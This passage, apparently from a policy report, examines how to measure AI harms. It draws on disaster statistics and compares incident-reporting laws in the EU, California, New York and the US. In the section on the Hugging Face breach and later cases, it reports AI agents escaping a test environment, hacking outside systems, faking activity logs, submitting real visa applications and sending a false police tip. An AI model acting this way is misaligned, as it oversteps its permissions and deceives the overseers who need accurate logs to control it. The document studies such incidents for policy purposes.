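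Finally, the estimate is best read as a measure of how often chatbots fall short in dangerous conversations, and it can't be converted into a number of suicides. Many people who receive an undesired reply come to no harm, and someone in danger might be harmed over thousands of messages, few of which look alarming alone. In the OECD's terms, most of the 4 million replies would be at most AI hazards (OECD).

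### Better evidence from car crashes

The same paper applies the method to self-driving cars in the United States. It measures harm using certain crashes that companies must report to the federal road safety regulator, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. For exposure, the researchers used industry figures to estimate the distance driven, at about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5, and Mitigating received a weight of 91%.

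The mileage for 2025 is extrapolated, and some crashes have more than one report. But an error in the mileage would change the harm rate instead of cancelling out, so the two sources could have given different results, which makes their agreement stronger evidence. The chatbot study's result looks similar but has much weaker support.

### Why cyberattacks and deepfake scams had no answer

For cyberattacks, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial organisations suffered data breaches in attacks that used AI. They relied on annual reports in which Verizon, an American telecoms company, pools cases from investigators, police forces and insurers. Between the two years they compared, breaches at organisations with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

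Neither trend is reliable for large organisations, because most records didn't give the victim's size and the contributors change from year to year. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so the researchers had to assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks used it. Exposure was even harder to measure. The researchers estimated that the world had 1,500 to 2,500 large financial firms, but a count of possible targets doesn't show how often they were attacked.

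Deepfake investment scams had better data on harm. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. In its 2025 annual report, the FBI included a section on AI for the first time and linked about 4,400 of the investment complaints to AI, with losses of $632 million. There is no matching figure for 2024, so the trend in AI-linked complaints is unknown. The 2025 figures are also probably too low, because many victims can't tell whether a video was fake.

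The number of attempts was again missing. Security companies report enormous increases in deepfakes, but they measure different things, such as attempts to fool call centres or identity checks. The researchers thought it more likely than not that attempts had grown faster than losses, which would mean people were getting better at spotting the scams. This was a guess, so they declined to classify the trend.

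Dividing the complaints by the number of internet users, which is easy to find and had barely changed, would have shown the harm rate rising by about half. This would show only that more people had complained, not whether each attempt had become more likely to succeed. A poor measure of exposure can be worse than none because it makes a raw count look like an adjusted rate.

Harms other than deliberate attacks have this problem too. The study also gave no estimate for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition in the United States. Campaigners had documented only two cases in 2024, and nobody keeps a national count of how often state and local police use the technology.

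### What companies could publish

AI companies could fill many of the gaps in the chatbot estimate with data they already hold. The most useful figures would be the number of conversations about self-harm in each country and month, with separate totals for teenagers. The companies could also take a random sample of real replies, remove anything that identifies the user, and ask independent clinicians to grade them. A harm rate based on those grades would describe ordinary use, unlike a rate from a test made up of difficult cases.

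Companies would also need to publish how accurately they detect dangerous conversations. OpenAI explains that a system able to find most of these conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Because dangerous conversations are so rare, even a tiny error rate has a large effect.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are at risk in a given week. A detector finds 80 of them and wrongly flags only 0.07% of everyone else, which is 70 people. It flags 150 users in total, so the reported figure is 0.15% when the true figure is 0.10%, and almost half the flags are wrong. If engineers later halved the false alarms, the reported figure would fall to 0.115%, and users' mental health would appear to have improved when it had not changed.

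OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools will change. The company could reduce this problem by running the old and new detectors on the same month of conversations and publishing both results. Analysts could then link the two series, much as a concordance table links old and new hazard codes.

Companies that supply the data would still have a conflict of interest. A firm facing lawsuits over suicides has good reason to choose definitions that make its product look safe. Outside auditors could check the sampling and grading without the company having to publish any conversations.

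### When to use a survey instead

Surveys avoid that conflict, and they can also detect trends in common harms such as scams and sexual deepfakes. Suppose 2% of adults lose money to a deepfake scam each year. A survey of 10,000 adults would find about 200 victims, give or take 28. If a second survey a year later found 250, the increase would probably be real. For a harm one-tenth as common, a rise from 20 victims to 25 could easily be due to chance.

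Surveys can also show what share of a harm is officially reported. Research for the US Federal Trade Commission, which Mengesha and colleagues cite, found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. At that rate, the 62,000 complaints in 2025 about the type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media would represent about 1.3 million victims.

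That total is uncertain because the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, before convincing deepfakes were common. Repeating the survey regularly would help analysts tell whether a rise in reported fraud reflects more fraud or better reporting.

Surveys give some idea of exposure to chatbots. In one from October 2025, 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. In another from spring 2025, 12% of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional support. Neither shows how many people discussed suicide or what replies they got. Researchers could ask about this in a survey, but some people would not want to answer, and the results would leave out those who had died. Surveys could provide an independent check on the companies' exposure figures, but assessing the quality of the replies would still require the conversations themselves.

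## The Sendai Framework's indicators and baselines

Company data and surveys can show progress only against a baseline. Governments set baselines for disasters in 2015, when they adopted the Sendai Framework and its seven global targets for 2030. A working group of experts then defined 38 indicators, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2017. Countries enter their figures in the online Sendai Framework Monitor. Many governments had kept loss records for their own planning, and these records became evidence of progress on an international commitment.

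Three of the targets deal with losses to people and property.

| Target | Indicator | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dead and missing people per 100,000 population | Average for 2020–2030 against 2005–2015 |
| B | Directly affected people per 100,000 population | Average for 2020–2030 against 2005–2015 |
| C | Direct economic loss relative to global GDP | Reduction by 2030, with no baseline period |

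"Directly affected" people include those who were injured or fell ill, and those whose homes or livelihoods were damaged. Target A, as worded in PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework Indicators*, is to "substantially reduce" disaster mortality. The target sets no percentage, so governments could argue over whether a modest fall counts as success.

Dividing losses by GDP corrects for economic growth, which the American list of billion-dollar disasters failed to do. Dividing deaths by population similarly corrects for population growth. But the population includes people who live nowhere near a flood plain or a fault line, so the indicator shows the burden on a country but is a poor measure of the danger to the people exposed.

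### Calculating the fall in deaths

The indicator for deaths is the average annual number of dead and missing people per 100,000 population. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives the deaths and rates for two decades, excluding COVID-19. It doesn't give the population, but 88,185 deaths at a rate of 2.11 per 100,000 imply about 4.2 billion people.

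| | 2005–2014 | 2015–2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 88,185 | 41,023 | −53% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 2.11 | 0.75 | −64% |
| Implied population covered | 4.2 billion | 5.5 billion | +31% |
| World population, average | 7.0 billion | 7.8 billion | +12% |

The population covered grew much faster than the world's population, so the later decade must include data from more countries, which affects the trend. If the original countries grew at the world's rate and the added countries had no disaster deaths, the death rate in the original countries would have fallen to about 0.88, a drop of 58% instead of 64%. If the added countries had unusually high disaster death rates, the original countries improved by more than 64%. This is quite possible, because the least developed countries have 12% of the reporting population and 28.7% of the deaths.

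Reported mortality therefore fell substantially on either assumption. But a few catastrophes can determine the result of such a comparison. The baseline includes the 2008 Myanmar cyclone, and a decade without such a storm would look safer even if warning systems had not improved.

The comparison is also provisional, because Target A covers 2020–2030 and nobody can make the final calculation until that period ends. Until then, UN reports use the latest ten years. The Statistics Division counts 2015 in the later decade, although the target's wording puts it in the baseline.

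### How complete the baseline is

The Monitor opened in 2018, so countries had to supply figures for the baseline years retrospectively. By October 2018, only 63 countries had provided figures on deaths for at least one year (UNDRR, 2019). According to UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics* (2026), 176 countries were reporting on the targets by October 2025, 87 of them on all seven. This doesn't mean that all 176 report deaths every year. The populations implied by the calculation above are about 60% of the world's people for the baseline decade and 70% for the later one.

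The baseline has also kept changing, even though the period it covers ended long ago. The following rates come from four sources: a 2021 UNDRR report, the United Nations midterm review, UNDRR's *Monitoring the Sendai Framework* (2024) and the 2026 snapshot.

| Published | Rate for 2005–2014 | Rate for the latest decade | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 1.98 | 1.32 (2011–2020) | 33% |
| Midterm review | 1.77 | 0.84 (2012–2021) | 53% |
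| October 2024 | 1.61 | 0.79 (2014–2023) | 51% |
| April 2026 | 2.12 | 0.75 (2016–2025) | 65% |

The baseline rose by 32% between the last two snapshots. The latest rate of 0.75 is 53% below the October 2024 baseline and 65% below the new one. Neither snapshot gives a reason for the revision. Thirteen more countries had reported by the latest snapshot, and others may have added deaths to earlier years. Both would be good reasons to revise the baseline, but a reader comparing the snapshots could credit governments with progress that came mostly from the revision.

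The data for the latest years also have gaps. Average deaths were about 8% lower in 2016–2025 than in 2015–2024, yet the death rate was 0.75 in both periods. These figures imply that the population covered fell from 5.5 billion to 5.1 billion, probably because some countries had not yet reported for 2025.

The labels on published figures also need checking. The 2026 snapshot gives 92,947 as the number of infrastructure units that countries reported damaged or destroyed between 2016 and 2025, while UNDRR's *Better data. Stronger decisions. Resilient communities* gives 929,470 for the same years. The smaller figure is evidently a yearly average.

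### When better records look like more harm

While the death rate fell, the number of people affected per 100,000 doubled, from 1,227 to 2,449. The UN Statistics Division attributes the contrast to better life-saving measures combined with growing exposure and vulnerability. That may well be right, but better recording could also explain part of the increase. In 2006, officials were probably more likely to record a death than a flooded kitchen, so records of people affected had more room to improve.

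A change in how deaths are recorded can be enough to make a trend misleading. In a hypothetical country, disaster deaths fall every year. In year 3, the government replaces a method that finds 40% of the deaths with one that finds 70%, and runs both methods for that year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True deaths | 1,000 | 950 | 900 | 850 | 800 |
| Old method | 400 | 380 | 360 | – | – |
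| New method | – | – | 630 | 595 | 560 |
| Linked series | 700 | 665 | 630 | 595 | 560 |

If the government publishes the old figures up to year 2 and the new ones afterwards, recorded deaths rise by 40%, from 400 to 560, while true deaths fall by 20%.

A statistician can correct the trend using year 3, when the two methods overlap. The new method counted 630 deaths that year and the old one 360, a ratio of 1.75. Multiplying the earlier figures by 1.75 gives the linked series, which falls by 20%, as the true deaths do. The linked figures are still 30% too low because the new method also misses deaths.

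Linking works only if the ratio in the overlap year also held in earlier years. If the old method had been improving, the statistician would inflate its later figures too much relative to the earlier ones. The ratio also differs between hazards. After Hurricane Ike in 2008, death certificates in Texas linked four deaths to the storm, while a special surveillance system found 74. That ratio would not suit earthquakes, where collapsed buildings leave less doubt about the cause of death. Even for hurricanes, it is very imprecise because it is based on only four death certificates.

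Governments also need a fixed case definition, because an overlap doesn't help if the definition of a death changes at the same time as the method. The case definition sets out which hazards and types of death count, and the time limit after the event. The United Nations midterm review gives 836,757 COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021 from the 37 countries that reported them. Adding these to the deaths for 2015–2024, for example, would raise the rate from 0.75 to about 2.3, above the baseline. Leaving out the pandemic is reasonable for judging flood defences and storm warnings, as long as every published figure is labelled as excluding it.

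UN guidance lets each country choose which causes of death to count and what cut-off dates to use. A government that keeps the same definition for 15 years can measure its own progress, but its death rate may not be comparable with its neighbour's.

The remaining remedy is to revise old data. Where the original records survive, staff can apply the new definition to them, which is better than multiplying by a ratio. They should keep the earlier version, explain each large change, and calculate a separate trend for the countries that supplied data in both periods. The separate trend would show how much of the fall in the Sendai death rate came from countries joining.

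An automated AI tracker could do all this with little effort. The OECD could run its old and new classifiers on the same year of news articles, whereas a government can't send investigators back to last year's floods. But the OECD's monitor relies on commercial language models, and it could not run this comparison later if the supplier withdrew one of them. It should therefore run both classifiers on the same articles before each change. When the OECD relabels older records, it is revising back data, and publishing a comparison of the old and new labels would make that revision more useful.

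### The Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework

The Sendai indicators specify what countries should report but leave much of the statistical method open. In March 2026 the UN Statistical Commission, which sets international statistical standards, endorsed the Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework to make those methods more consistent.

Katsanakis's *Advancing Disaster-Related Statistics* (2026) dates the General Assembly's endorsement of common standards to 2017 and the Commission's request for a framework to 2019. Adoption therefore took seven years from the request and nine from the endorsement, even though the drafters could draw on a regional framework that Asian and Pacific countries had endorsed in 2018. Adoption alone doesn't produce comparable figures. UNDRR's *UN endorses Global Framework to strengthen disaster-related statistics* (2026) notes that the framework adds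 no reporting obligations and that countries can decide how to implement it. The Commission has asked the expert group behind the framework to write practical guidance.

The framework separates information that loss databases often mix together. The figures in this table describe an invented flood.

| Table | What it covers | Entry for the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Hazardous events and disasters | 1 flood |
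| Impact | Harm to people, assets and economic activity | 12 deaths, 300 damaged homes |
| Exposure | People, assets and activity in the hazard area | 40,000 residents |
| Vulnerability | Characteristics that make harm more likely | 9,000 residents in badly built homes |

In a country of ten million people, 12 deaths give a Sendai indicator of 0.12 per 100,000. Among the 40,000 residents of the flood plain, the same 12 deaths give a rate of 30 per 100,000. If the government moved half of those residents to higher ground, the exposure table would show the change even in a year without a flood. Other tables cover risk-reduction spending and coping capacity, such as early warning systems.

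The Inter-Agency Expert Group on Disaster-related Statistics also gives detailed advice on double counting, a problem that AI trackers share. If one disaster hits three regions, each region counts it once, and the national office subtracts two from the total. Unique event identifiers make this correction unnecessary. Similarly, someone displaced by two floods in one year counts as two impacts but one person. The group recommends publishing totals for both impacts and people where the data allow it.

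A sudden event that runs past the end of the year counts in the year it started. An event that lasts several years counts in each of them. This gives sensible annual figures, but anyone who adds them together will count a drought from 2021 to 2023 as three droughts unless they read the notes.

The group's advice on chains of events differs from EM-DAT's practice of recording all losses under one main disaster type. The group wants separate entries for a flood and the disease outbreak it causes, each with its own deaths. Where staff can't separate the effects, it advises them to choose the closest event and document the choice. In the group's example, deaths in buildings that fall during an earthquake may be recorded under structural collapse. A country that followed this example could report few earthquake deaths, while EM-DAT would count the deaths in collapsed buildings under earthquakes.

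The group sets stricter rules for monetary estimates. Damage should be valued at the cost of restoring an asset to its earlier condition, at pre-event prices and excluding improvements. Lost wages should not be added to lost output, because the value of output already includes them. An estimate of what AI-related failures cost businesses could use both rules unchanged.

Each country decides how serious a disruption must be to count as a disaster, so two countries could follow the Sendai Framework and still count disasters differently. Their figures for deaths should be easier to compare.

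A larger gap is that the impact tables leave out long-term effects such as lasting poverty, chronic illness and reduced schooling. UNDRR's *FAQs on the Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework (G-DRSF)* explains that cumulative processes without clear boundaries count as underlying risks, not losses. This rule is workable for disasters, but an AI account that used it would leave out growing dependence on chatbots and years of biased credit decisions.

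### The role of national statistical offices

Disaster agencies are often the first to count the dead and record the damage. Under the framework, national statistical offices coordinate the figures, check their quality and apply standard classifications. These offices already run censuses, maintain long-running data series and protect confidential records, and they are supposed to be independent of political and commercial pressure. The framework doesn't change any agency's legal powers, so a statistical office may still need a new law or agreement before a ministry will share its data.

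A statistical office could do much the same for AI harms. It could add questions about scams to a household survey, or match complaints with death records without publishing names. It could also decide when to revise a series, though a ministry promoting AI might prefer to make that decision itself. But the office would depend on police forces, health services and companies for most of the records, and few of them collect information on AI consistently.

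### What could serve as a baseline for AI harms

AI harms have no baseline period like the Sendai Framework's 2005–2015, a decade that governments could reconstruct from existing inventories. Older AI records have the same weakness as EM-DAT's pre-2000 data, but to a greater degree, because trackers changed their methods while the technology was spreading. There are at least three alternatives to such a baseline. American investment fraud is a useful test for all of them because it has official figures and only some of it involves AI. The FBI linked about 4,400 of its 73,000 investment fraud complaints in 2025 to AI.

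| Baseline | Result for investment fraud | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI-linked harm in a recent period, under one definition | 4,400 complaints in 2025, or 1.3 per 100,000 Americans | Changes as victims learn to recognise AI |
| The same harm with or without AI | 14 complaints per 100,000 in 2024, 21 in 2025 | Can't show how much of the rise AI caused |
| AI-linked harm per use | None | Nobody knows how many scams criminals attempt |

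A baseline from a recent period with a single definition would match the Sendai method most closely. The period need not last ten years. Investment fraud is so common that chance would usually change a count of 4,400 by only about 130 either way. Deaths linked to chatbots are much rarer, so a baseline for them would need to cover several years.

The main problem with this baseline is that AI may become part of almost every fraud. About 6% of the complaints in 2025 had a known link to AI. If that share rose to 60% because criminals changed their tools, and the total stayed at 73,000, AI-linked complaints would rise tenfold with no increase in victims.

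Counting all investment fraud doesn't require victims to know whether software generated a video, and it measures the total harm, which a finance ministry probably cares about most. But the rise from 2024 to 2025 could have had causes unrelated to AI, such as a cryptocurrency boom or a campaign that encouraged victims to report. Even if all 4,400 AI-linked frauds happened only because of AI, they would explain less than a fifth of the increase. The FBI surely missed some AI-linked frauds, so AI's contribution could be larger.

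Ideally, analysts would compare actual fraud with the level expected without AI. They could estimate that level by extending the trend from before voice cloning and deepfakes became convincing, as researchers did to estimate expected deaths in Puerto Rico. The estimate would become less reliable every year because payment systems and policing also change. Banks also use AI to stop fraud, so the difference between actual and expected fraud would measure AI's net effect.

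AI-linked frauds can also be compared with frauds that have no known link to AI. The average loss in 2025 was about $144,000 for AI-linked complaints and $117,000 for the rest. AI might make scams more effective, but investigators may also look harder for AI when losses are large. Some of the frauds with no known link may still have involved AI.

A rate per use is the right baseline when the product itself causes the harm and each use carries a similar risk. Crashes per million miles work well for driverless cars because companies and regulators can measure both crashes and miles. Dividing frauds by the number of chatbot users would be close to meaningless, because nearly all users have nothing to do with fraud.

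For deliberate harms, the Sendai denominators are better. Total investment fraud losses in 2025 were roughly 0.03% of US GDP, and the AI-linked part was about 0.002%. Statistical offices should publish both figures together. If the AI-linked part rises while the total stays flat, criminals may be switching methods, or victims may be recognising AI more often. A rise in both would be a reason to investigate.

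### Indicators that countries could report now

Some AI indicators could start with existing records, but most would cover one country or one type of harm.

| Indicator | Could reporting start now? |
|---|---|
| Driverless car crashes per million miles | Yes, where companies must report crashes and mileage, as in California |
| Investment fraud per 100,000 people and relative to GDP, with the AI-linked part | Yes in the United States, with 2025 as the first year for the AI-linked part |
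| Court decisions that find invented citations, by year of decision | Yes, as a minimum |
| Adults who lost money to a suspected AI scam or found a sexual deepfake of themselves | After the first survey |
| Deaths linked to chatbots per 100,000 people | Only as allegations, separate from established cases |
| Total direct loss from AI relative to GDP | No |

The fraud indicator is closest to Target C, and the survey indicator is closest to Target B. The survey should run alongside the FBI's figures from the start, because an easier complaint form could produce a false increase, as the new method did in the invented country.

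No measure of AI harm yet comes close to Target A. Governments could divide the total number of alleged deaths by the population, but lawsuits and news stories are a poor measure of deaths. No country has figures for most of the harms that a total economic loss would need to include. A percentage of GDP based only on fraud and car crashes would look official but leave out wrongful benefit decisions, the lost jobs of people falsely accused, and losses that companies kept private.

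## The OECD reporting framework and the laws on serious AI incidents

Companies hold many of the records needed to account for AI harm, but until recently few had to report AI incidents to a public body. The EU and California now require some companies to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 2027. The OECD has published a common reporting framework, in effect a standard form, that could make reports from different countries comparable.

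### How 88 criteria became 29

Perset and colleagues built the framework from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's news monitor, its portal on product recalls, and its scheme for classifying AI systems. They found 88 criteria, or facts a report could record, in these sources. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 that filled gaps, such as the amount of harm and who submits the report.

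Anyone can report, including victims, companies and regulators. Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system relates to it;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- the severity;
- the type of harm.

The optional criteria include the system's name, task and degree of autonomy, the groups it harmed, the industry, the date and the country. Keeping most of the form optional is sensible, since victims may give up if they have to answer all 29 questions. However, reports that omit the date and the country can't be used to compare years or countries.

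*From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an OECD article about the framework, describes a woman who sent €830,000 to scammers who used deepfake videos to pose as the actor Brad Pitt. A report on her case could meet all seven mandatory criteria without giving the amount she lost, when she lost it or where she lived.

The form is also weak on exposure, victims and confidence in the cause.

| Information | What the form records | Weakness |
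|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Breadth of deployment, from a pilot project to use across several countries (optional) | No number of users, uses or decisions |
| Victims | Deaths, injuries and the number of "affected stakeholders" (optional) | The specified answer format is multiple choice |
| Confidence in the cause | Nothing | An allegation and a court's finding look the same |

Read literally, the multiple-choice format would let someone tick "death" without saying how many people died. This may be an oversight and would be easy to fix.

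The question about AI's role is more useful, because it separates the cause from the harm. Submitters can choose several of its six answers, which include "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". However, one answer combines overreliance with intentional misuse, so a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by an AI tool would get the same label as someone who uses face recognition to spy on people.

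The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD, approved the framework in December 2024. No government appears to have adopted all 29 criteria for its own reports. In draft guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) aimed to align with the OECD "wherever possible". A government can make more criteria mandatory, which would fix the missing dates and countries in its own reports. Comparisons between countries would still depend on other governments doing the same.

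### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act creates two separate duties to report a "serious incident". Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is for, such as hiring or credit scoring. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to health;
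- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
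- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last of these doesn't require harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion.

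New York's RAISE Act originally had its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The legislature replaced it with California's definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, will also take effect at the beginning of 2027.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
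| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
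| Recipient | National authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases | DIGIT, a new state agency |
| Publication | No public register | No public register | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Annual report |
| Applies from | August 2026 in the original timetable | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | Beginning of 2027 |

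The start date for Article 73 is the least certain. When the Commission released its draft guidance in 2025, the law firm Hunton gave the date as August 2026. The Commission has since proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so the reporting duty may cover few of these systems for now.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. India has announced a national AI incident database, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of discussions among 36 experts. The database would include biased outcomes and malicious use as well as safety failures, so it could cover far more than the American state laws do.

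### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. They then broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an independent investigation by the research non-profit METR found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

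GovAI notes that California officials considered the breach below the state's reporting threshold. The provision on loss of control does not apply because the breach is not known to have killed or injured anyone. The faked logs look more like the deception that SB 53 covers, but to qualify they would also have to materially increase catastrophic risk, and people could reasonably disagree about whether they did.

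The gap results partly from a political compromise. According to the San Francisco Public Press, California lawmakers weakened a provision so that companies have to report hacking only when it causes physical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called on lawmakers to strengthen SB 53.

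OpenAI notified the EU. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

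Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Some think the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. Fischer and Presta also doubt that the breach caused any of the four kinds of harm in the definition. They add that the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents but isn't binding. However, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

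Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had filed no formal report on two other incidents. In one, independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. In the other incident, OpenAI's agents had used a German-language website as a makeshift message board.

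The EU's count therefore includes one of the three events. A company that read the law more broadly and reported all three would appear to have three times as many serious incidents.

### What this does to a count by jurisdiction

The laws differ even more on harms that don't involve hacking. The last two cases in this table are hypothetical, and the answers for them are judgements about how the definitions would probably apply.

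| Event | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | Reported | Below the threshold |
| A benefits agency's model wrongly accuses 5,000 families | Probably reportable once Article 73 covers the system | Not reportable |
| A chatbot contributes to one suicide | Possibly reportable | Probably not reportable |

A ranking of jurisdictions by official reports would show one incident in the EU and none in California for a breach by AI agents from a San Francisco company. It would show which regulator received a report, not where the harm happened, and would make the EU look worse because its law is broader.

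From 2027 the opposite error, counting one incident several times, becomes possible. A catastrophe involving a frontier model could lead to reports in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, so adding the four totals would count it four times. If the authorities publish only anonymised summaries, outsiders won't be able to find the duplicates. A shared incident number, like the one EM-DAT gives to a flood that crosses a border, would let outsiders find them even if the authorities didn't name the company.

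### The US federal process

The US federal government began building its own reporting process in October 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, traces it to incidents that Anthropic disclosed that month. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department did not process any of them.

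The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day three federal bodies issued voluntary advice on handling incidents that occur while companies train and test models: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, and the standards institute NIST.

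Their guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's manipulation was the main cause. A control near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can report both kinds of event to the three agencies.

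The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly be a control incident, and so, probably, would the visa applications. The broadest American definition is in voluntary guidance, while the binding state laws use a much narrower one. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such breakouts. They also thought that no breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition. An analyst who switched from state reports to federal ones could see the count jump from zero to dozens with no change in the models' behaviour.

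Under federal guidance, companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, and reconstruct what the agents did. These steps would help investigators attribute harm, but only once someone notices the incident. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September, and it told the police in early October.

New York's 72-hour deadline is 12 days shorter than California's usual one, but that makes little difference if a company takes two months to discover an incident. Deadlines that run from discovery also give companies little reason to search their logs. But some delays occur after discovery. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox.

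### When other governments should be told

An incident can matter abroad even if it is too small to trigger a national law. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when to involve other governments, which they apply in sequence:

1. AI was a cause, with a stated level of confidence.
2. No exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
3. Some events qualify immediately, even without confirmed harm. These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer.
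4. Incidents with the same root cause within a set period count together.
5. The harm fits a recognised category and reaches at least level 4 on a five-level scale.
6. Containing it requires cooperation between countries.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that could affect other systems or countries.

Depending on the answers, officials would escalate the incident, alert other governments or take no international action. The researchers tried this on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

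Grouping related incidents made a large difference. Users of Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, created sexual images of people without their consent at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, so a system that assessed each one separately would never escalate them. EU rules already require financial firms to combine IT incidents that share a root cause.

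The test also exposed a problem with the severity scale. The researchers classified both the Grok images and a pattern of psychological harm from chatbots as cases for escalation, but they acknowledge that neither reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both classifications therefore seem to have depended on the researchers' judgement, and another team could have classified the cases differently.

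The Hugging Face breach, which happened after this analysis, would probably qualify immediately as a loss of control. Yet the researchers classified an earlier case, in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer, as only an alert. The classification of such cases depends heavily on how "control" is defined.

Slow harms need a different trigger for reporting. Dependence on chatbots affects people in many countries every day, so it would always meet the cross-border criteria, and officials would soon ignore the warnings. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring its rate and reporting an abnormal rise, as financial firms do with fraud losses. This would require companies to agree on what to measure and to publish it regularly, which they don't yet do.

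### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from companies and professionals, and citizen reports from victims, journalists and watchdogs. They looked at reporting in other industries. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. In transport, independent boards investigate the causes of accidents and recommend safety measures.

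Mandatory reporting is the best way to get information that only companies hold. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the first to see dangerous behaviour but have the least reason to report it, while outsiders may see the harm without knowing its cause.

Company reports alone would still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Those incidents were technical failures, which software detects well. Software is probably much worse at detecting that a model has wrongly denied someone a loan, so a regulator would also need reports from applicants.

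Citizen reports have the opposite weakness. They are easier to submit in a country with active journalists and consumer groups, and many victims don't know that AI was involved. Statistics should list the three kinds of report in separate columns, because a popular new complaints website would sharply increase a country's citizen reports but might not change its mandatory reports.

### The cost of candour

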